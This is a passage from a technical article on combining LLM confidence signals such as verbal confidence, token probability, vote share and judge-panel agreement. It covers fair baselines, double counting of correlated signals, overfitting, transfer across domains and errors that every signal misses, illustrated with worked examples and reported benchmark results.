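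Each sum runs over the digits d from 0 to 9. Suppose a model outputs a confidence of 95% for two answers. For the first, the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.98 and 8 with probability 0.02, which contributes 89.8. For the second, it is 9 with probability 0.70, 8 with probability 0.25 and 7 with probability 0.05, which contributes 86.5. If the units digit is 5 with probability 0.80 and 0 otherwise, it adds 4 for both answers. The refined reports are 93.8% and 90.5%, so the system can rank the first answer above the second.

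The formula is an approximation because the probabilities for the units digit are conditional on the tens digit the model wrote. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses only one digit after "0." and treats it as the midpoint of its range, so a 9 stands for 0.95.

The August work tested the two-digit formula with Qwen3-32B on four text-classification datasets. AUARC is the area under the curve that plots accuracy against the share of answers the system rejects.

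| Signal | AUROC | AUARC | ECE | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.661 | 0.713 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Expected value over digits | 0.670 | 0.736 | 0.234 | 1.7 |
| Stated number averaged over four samples | 0.678 | 0.734 | 0.238 | 6.8 |
| Token probability of the class label | 0.623 | 0.723 | 0.283 | 1.0 |

The refined and plain reports had an average rank correlation of 0.89, so most of their information is the same. The refined report's main benefit is its finer scale. On one dataset, the plain report took only eight values, and a system using it had to reject 39.7% of the answers to reach 98% accuracy on the rest, compared with 28.1% using the refined report. AUROC rose by only 0.009, and calibration hardly changed. A model that puts nearly all its probability on the digits it writes would gain even less.

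### Measuring a gain fairly

A combination that uses ten samples should be compared with the best single signal from ten samples. If the prompts differ in length, total tokens are a better measure of compute than the number of calls. Drawing more samples can also change the majority answer, and therefore whether it is labeled correct. Any difference between using one sample and using eight may then come from the changed answers as well as from a better signal, so it is safer to fix the answers first and score the same ones with every method.

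Combining signals can add little to the best single signal. In the benchmark by Wang and Zhang, the best hybrid on open-ended questions was SteerConf, which multiplies average stated confidence by its stability across prompts and by agreement among the answers. Its average AUROC was about 0.826, compared with 0.825 for asking the model to spread its confidence over several candidate answers and averaging over five samples. This verbal method was also better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.09 compared with 0.16 for SteerConf. SteerConf would have looked like a large improvement if compared only with an ordinary single verbal report, which had an AUROC of 0.722.

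The researcher should choose the baseline and fit the weights on data kept out of the final test. Elahi and colleagues use one set of validation answers to calibrate each model's confidence, another to fit the combination, and a separate test set to evaluate the result. The baseline should have access to the same labels as the combination. Small tuning sets limit what a combination can learn. Wang and Zhang set aside 50 examples, which would include only 15 errors if 30% of the answers were wrong.

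The confidence interval for a gain should come from bootstrapping the difference between the two AUROCs on the same questions. Suppose each AUROC has a standard error of 0.02 and the errors correlate at 0.90 because both scores depend on the same questions. The standard error of the difference is then 0.009, so a gain of 0.02 would have a 95% interval from about 0.002 to 0.038. Treating the two AUROCs as independent would give an interval from −0.035 to 0.075, which includes zero.

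The intervals also need to reflect the right source of variation. Del and colleagues repeatedly drew samples from a pool of ten answers per question but kept the questions fixed. Their margins describe how much the results would vary with new answers to the same questions, and could be too narrow for new questions. Elahi and colleagues used a sign test, counting how often their method won across 30 combinations of model pair and dataset. In this test, 20 wins are just enough for a one-sided p-value below 0.05. The test does not use the size of each gain, and it assumes the comparisons are independent, although the model pairs came from a pool of only 14 models.

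A gain in predicting one target may not carry over to another. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), adding verbal confidence to a regression raised AUROC from 0.766 to 0.865, but the regression predicted the model's later verdict on its answer. It also used the answer's correctness as an input, which a deployed system wouldn't know.

Researchers should report discrimination and calibration separately, because a combination can improve one without the other. Elahi and colleagues multiplied their combined log-odds by a fitted factor to correct for overlap between the models. This improved ECE and the Brier score without changing the order of the answers.

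Even measures of discrimination can depend on how the researcher handles ties. In the text-classification tests, vote shares from four samples had the highest AUARC of five methods (0.808) when straight lines joined the points on the curve, but the lowest (0.683) when steps did. Steps are fairer because joining the points with straight lines credits the method for rejection rates that no threshold on the vote share can produce.

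## When an added signal contributes nothing or makes the result worse

Suppose a model's answers are right half the time, and two signals each give a particular answer an 80% chance of being right, or odds of 4 to 1. If the signals are independent among right answers and among wrong ones, we can multiply their odds to get 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the second signal is a copy of the first, the probability is still 80%, and multiplying the odds would overstate it by counting the same evidence twice.

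### Double counting

Most pairs of signals fall between these two cases. Suppose k equally good signals follow bell curves with the same spread among right answers and among wrong ones, and each pair correlates at ρ within each group. Then, from even odds:

combined log-odds = n_eff × average log-odds, where n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Here n_eff is the effective number of independent signals. For two signals at 80%:

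| Correlation within each group | n_eff | Correct combined confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 86% |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 82% |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 80% |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. They also found that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly.

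Double counting a signal can worsen calibration without changing the ranking of answers. Suppose a calibrated signal gives half of the answers an 80% probability of being correct and the rest 20%. Counting it twice, as if it were two independent signals, changes these probabilities to 94% and 6%. This raises ECE from 0 to 0.14, but the order of the answers stays the same, and so does the AUROC.

Duplicating a signal makes the ranking worse when the copies together wrongly outweigh a third signal. Suppose two copies of a signal each give an answer a 70% chance of being correct, and an independent signal gives it 20%. The correct combined estimate is 37%, but counting the copies separately raises it to 58%. The answer then wrongly ranks above one that all three signals put at 50%.

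Even signals with no information can cause overconfidence. If a model is right 80% of the time and two signals each give 80% to every answer, multiplying their odds produces 94%, because this counts the model's overall accuracy twice. To avoid this, a researcher can start from the log-odds of the overall accuracy and add only the difference between each signal's log-odds and that starting value.

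When signals are double counted, answers with a combined confidence of 94% are right far less often than that, even though AUROC looks normal. An evaluator can confirm the problem by fitting a logistic regression that predicts whether labelled answers are correct from the summed log-odds alone. If the prior odds are even, the slope should be near 1 for two independent calibrated signals and near 0.5 for two copies of the same calibrated signal.

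A panel of language models that judges other models' outputs can be barely more accurate than its best member if the models tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (n_eff = 2.2). The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% if their errors had been independent. A third of the items were ones on which human annotators disagreed most, so some of the shared errors may reflect a debatable answer key.

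A panel of judges can be useful even when its n_eff is low. The 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* (2026) were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat every individual judge. Adding judges can also raise n_eff and still make the result worse. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 together had an n_eff of only 1.4, but their majority vote was right on 93.3% of the pairs of responses. Adding three Gemini models and five weaker open models raised n_eff to 3.8 but lowered the majority vote's accuracy to 91.5%.

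Dependence also affects significance tests. In up to 28% of their comparisons, Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference only when they treated every vote as a separate observation.

### Coverage, geometry and verbal confidence

*Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, 2026) tested what three groups of signals add to each other when only a model's text is available. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B answered questions from GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Each model wrote five chains of reasoning per question without seeing the options. Another model, the proposer, wrote three lists of candidate answers. The three models, three datasets and two different proposers made 18 settings of about 200 questions each.

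The three groups, which the paper calls channels, work as follows:

- **Coverage** measures how often the proposer's lists contain the right answer, according to a judge model.
- **Geometry** measures how close the reasoning comes to one candidate answer. An embedding model turns overlapping 30-word stretches of the reasoning into vectors and compares the second-to-last one with each candidate. The gap between the closest two candidates is the most informative feature. The channel also includes vote share and vote entropy, so it partly measures sampling consistency.
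- **Verbal confidence** comes from showing the model its own reasoning and asking for a number from 0 to 100. The features are the mean, spread and minimum of the repeated ratings.

A logistic regression turned each channel into one score, and another combined the three scores. Likelihood-ratio tests then checked whether each channel added information beyond what the other two provided.

| Channel | Median AUROC alone | Settings in which it added information |
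|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.72 | 18 of 18 |
| Geometry | 0.66 | 16 of 18 |
| Verbal confidence | 0.61 | 6 of 18 |

If verbal confidence never added anything, about one of the 18 tests would still be significant by chance, so six significant results are more than chance would explain. With 200 questions per setting, the other 12 tests could have missed small contributions.

The combination of all three channels beat the best single channel in 17 of 18 settings, with a median gain of about 0.05 and a median AUROC of 0.78. The exception was Llama on MMLU-Pro with Claude as proposer, where coverage alone had an AUROC of 0.70 and the combination had 0.67.

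Beating the best single channel doesn't show that all three are needed. Coverage and geometry without verbal confidence had a median AUROC of 0.80, slightly higher than with it. We counted how the AUROC changed when verbal confidence joined the other two:

| Model | Higher | Unchanged | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 | 1 | 3 |

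Many of these changes are small enough to be noise, but the counts support the paper's advice to include verbal confidence only where tests show it helps.

Coverage can't be computed in a deployed system, because the judge needs the answer key to check the proposer's lists. If the scored answer always comes from those lists, coverage also predicts some errors by construction, since the scored answer can't be right when the lists omit the right answer.

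This also weakens the paper's main result, in which the three channels with four samples beat the vote share from eight samples in all six multiple-choice settings, by a median of 0.075. Another comparison is more convincing because it doesn't use coverage as a signal. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues kept the majority answer and compared two scores for it, and the geometric score had a higher AUROC than vote share by a median of 0.060.

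### A good signal that adds nothing

In the six multiple-choice settings, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues also measured how much verbal confidence adds to geometry alone:

| Setting | AUROC of verbal confidence | Gain from adding it to geometry |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Claude | 0.787 | 0.017 |
| MedQA, Gemini | 0.751 | 0.002 |
| MMLU-Pro, Claude | 0.738 | 0.112 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemini | 0.633 | 0.016 |
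| GPQA, Gemini | 0.628 | 0.055 |
| GPQA, Claude | 0.580 | 0.006 |

Gemini's verbal confidence was a good signal on MedQA but added only 0.002, while Claude's was a slightly worse signal on MMLU-Pro and added 0.112. Across the six settings, the rank correlation between a signal's own AUROC and the amount it added was 0.03, so a signal's own AUROC was almost no help in predicting how much it would add.

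A signal may be redundant if it has a high AUROC on its own but barely changes the AUROC of the combination when added. Bootstrapping the difference in held-out AUROC with and without the signal tests this. An interval that stays close to zero is good evidence that the signal is redundant, while a wide interval that includes zero only means there were too few questions to tell.

### Too many features for the data

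An earlier experiment in the same paper combined the geometric score with four other features, including agreement among the sampled answers and agreement between Gemini and Claude.

| Setting | Geometric score alone | All five features | Without the geometric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Gemini | 0.821 | 0.826 | 0.577 |
| MedQA, Claude | 0.753 | 0.752 | 0.519 |
| GPQA, Gemini | 0.710 | 0.701 | 0.560 |
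| GPQA, Claude | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.605 |

The combination did worse than the geometric score alone in three of the four settings. The paper emphasises how much AUROC falls without the geometric score, but that drop shows that the score matters, not that the other four features help. Those features each had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.63, so the regression had to estimate four extra weights for features that carried very little information.

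The Gemini data on GPQA also had too few questions. Five-fold cross-validation on 117 questions leaves about 94 for fitting, and at most 47 of those can have the rarer outcome. Under the earlier guideline of ten such cases per signal, five signals require 50.

The harm from useless features is easy to calculate for linear regression. Suppose a signal explains 25% of the variance in correctness, and a researcher with 200 answers adds 20 columns of random numbers. On average, R² rises to about 0.33 on those answers but falls to about 0.16 on new ones.

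Activation probes have far more features, so they can gain a lot from dropping some. *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (2026) cut the features from 2,560 to 250. With the best selection method for each benchmark, AUROC rose by 0.062, to 0.689, on medical questions and by 0.044, to 0.807, on reading comprehension.

A combination with too many features shows a large gain on the training answers that disappears or reverses on new ones. Its weights may also change sign between folds. To confirm the cause, the researcher can refit the combination on increasing numbers of labelled answers. If the loss on new answers shrinks as labels are added, the features may be useful but need more data. If they do no better than the same number of random columns even with many labels, they probably contain nothing useful.

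### Information about a different target

A signal can have unique variance unrelated to correctness, as verbal confidence seems to when it predicts which answers a model will withhold. Adding such a signal makes the result worse if the researcher fits the weights to the wrong target.

Suppose token probability correlates at 0.50 with correctness and 0.40 with commitment, while verbal confidence correlates at 0.15 with correctness and 0.50 with commitment. The two signals correlate at 0.30 with each other. Verbal confidence then adds nothing when the two are combined to predict correctness. But a regression that predicts commitment gives verbal confidence a weight of 0.42 and token probability a weight of 0.27. The resulting score correlates at 0.35 with correctness, compared with 0.50 for token probability alone.

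*Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) found that some features inside a model track uncertainty and others track incorrectness. Suppressing the uncertainty features severely reduced accuracy, while suppressing the incorrectness features had no measurable effect. A combination trained to predict entropy could therefore rely on features that carry little information about errors.

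An added signal can improve predictions of abstention, agreement or the model's own verdict without improving predictions of correctness. Refitting the same regressions with and without the signal, using correctness labels from an answer key or human graders, shows whether this has happened.

### Weights that stop fitting in a new domain

Even weights fitted to correctness on one set of questions may not suit another. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) compared P(True) with length-normalised option probability. For Qwen2.5 7B, P(True) had a much higher AUROC on the science questions of ARC-Challenge (0.886 against 0.555), but its advantage was much smaller on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions (0.667 against 0.593).

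For TinyLlama 1.1B, P(True) did slightly better than option probability on ARC-Challenge, but its AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.363 under the same prompt. Wrong answers on TruthfulQA tended to get higher P(True) values than correct ones, so a combination that gave P(True) a positive weight would move wrong answers up the ranking.

A combination of a few chosen features may transfer to new datasets better than a probe trained directly on thousands of activations, as it did in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025). But *U-Space* (2026) tested this method and four probes, and found that good results on one benchmark often failed to transfer to others. For one of the five methods, the average AUROC fell from 0.754 to 0.616. The drop was smaller after controlling for answer length, from 0.720 to 0.635, so part of what failed to transfer was probably a link between length and correctness.

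More flexible methods don't seem to solve the problem. In *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), higher-capacity probes didn't consistently transfer better than linear ones. Kale found no stable improvement from training on one domain, such as factual recall, and testing on another, such as mathematics. A trained head may even track something different on unfamiliar questions, as the arithmetic and medical results suggested.

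If the combination scores worse than its best single signal in a new domain, an evaluator can test whether the weights are the cause by labeling a sample of answers from that domain, refitting only the weights on part of the sample, and scoring the combination on the rest. If refitting restores the gain, the old weights were wrong for that domain. If it doesn't, the signals probably hold less information there, or the sample is too small to estimate the weights.

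A simple rule with no fitted weights is a useful baseline. Hossain and colleagues built a selector that chose among four voting rules using 100 labelled examples. On eight new factuality datasets, it chose a plain majority vote every time.

### Errors that every signal misses

No weighting can help when all the signals give high confidence to the same wrong answers, as they often do for errors that a model repeats in every sample. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) tested an extreme case with 500 unanswerable questions. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B confidently invented answers to between 88% and 93% of them. Chauhan tried to detect these answers by combining token probabilities, agreement among samples and ratings from judge models, but the AUROC stayed between 0.41 and 0.61 whatever the weights.

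For Llama, a probe trained on trivia questions had an AUROC of 0.43 at the last layer but 0.63 at layer 8, so the activations may contain some information that the outputs lack. The responses that didn't count as inventions were presumably refusals or hedges, so these results may not apply to wrong answers to ordinary questions.

Boubnovski Martell and colleagues looked at errors where no sample contained the right answer. Vote share distinguished these errors from correct answers poorly, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.61 across six settings. Verbal confidence had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.77 and the geometric score had 0.61 to 0.88, so both could catch some errors that vote share misses.

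Signals may share a blind spot if many errors remain among the answers with the highest combined confidence and changing the weights hardly helps. To confirm this, the evaluator can take only the answers on which all the signals are confident and check whether any signal still separates right answers from wrong ones. If none does, the system needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a document search. A second model may not be enough, because all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent.

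### Disagreement that a combined score hides

Suppose one answer has a token probability of 0.90 and a vote share of 0.30, and another has 0.30 and 0.90. Averaging the two signals gives 0.60 for both answers. The first might come from a chain of reasoning that ended confidently while other chains reached different answers. The second might have a low token probability only because it can be worded in many ways. Checking the reasoning could help with the first, but the second may need no action.

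In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a single confidence score can show that an output is risky without showing why. The reason matters because an ambiguous request, for example, calls for a clarifying question, while weak evidence calls for another search. Consistent with this, *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that hybrid scores gave diminishing returns when several sources of uncertainty were present at once.

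Disagreement between signals can also be uninformative. Ghosh and colleagues calibrated verbal confidence and sampling consistency, subtracted the second from the first, and found no association between the difference and features such as question length or the presence of digits. Some features predicted the type of disagreement in the pooled data, but none did so significantly within a single cell. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) gives an example of an image question where token confidence gave 80% to the right option and verbal confidence gave 65% to a wrong one. A single example can't show how often such a disagreement is useful.

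If answers with nearly the same combined score differ in accuracy depending on which signal is lower, that is a sign that the score hides a disagreement between the signals. To test for this, a researcher can add the product of the two signals to a regression that already contains both and check whether held-out AUROC improves. Adding their difference would change nothing, because it is a linear combination of the two signals already in the regression.

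Even if the groups have the same accuracy, their answers may need different remedies. An evaluator can test this by randomly assigning the answers in each group to a clarifying question, a document search or no action, then comparing how many errors each option corrects. If the best remedy differs between the groups, the system should keep the separate signals alongside the combined score.
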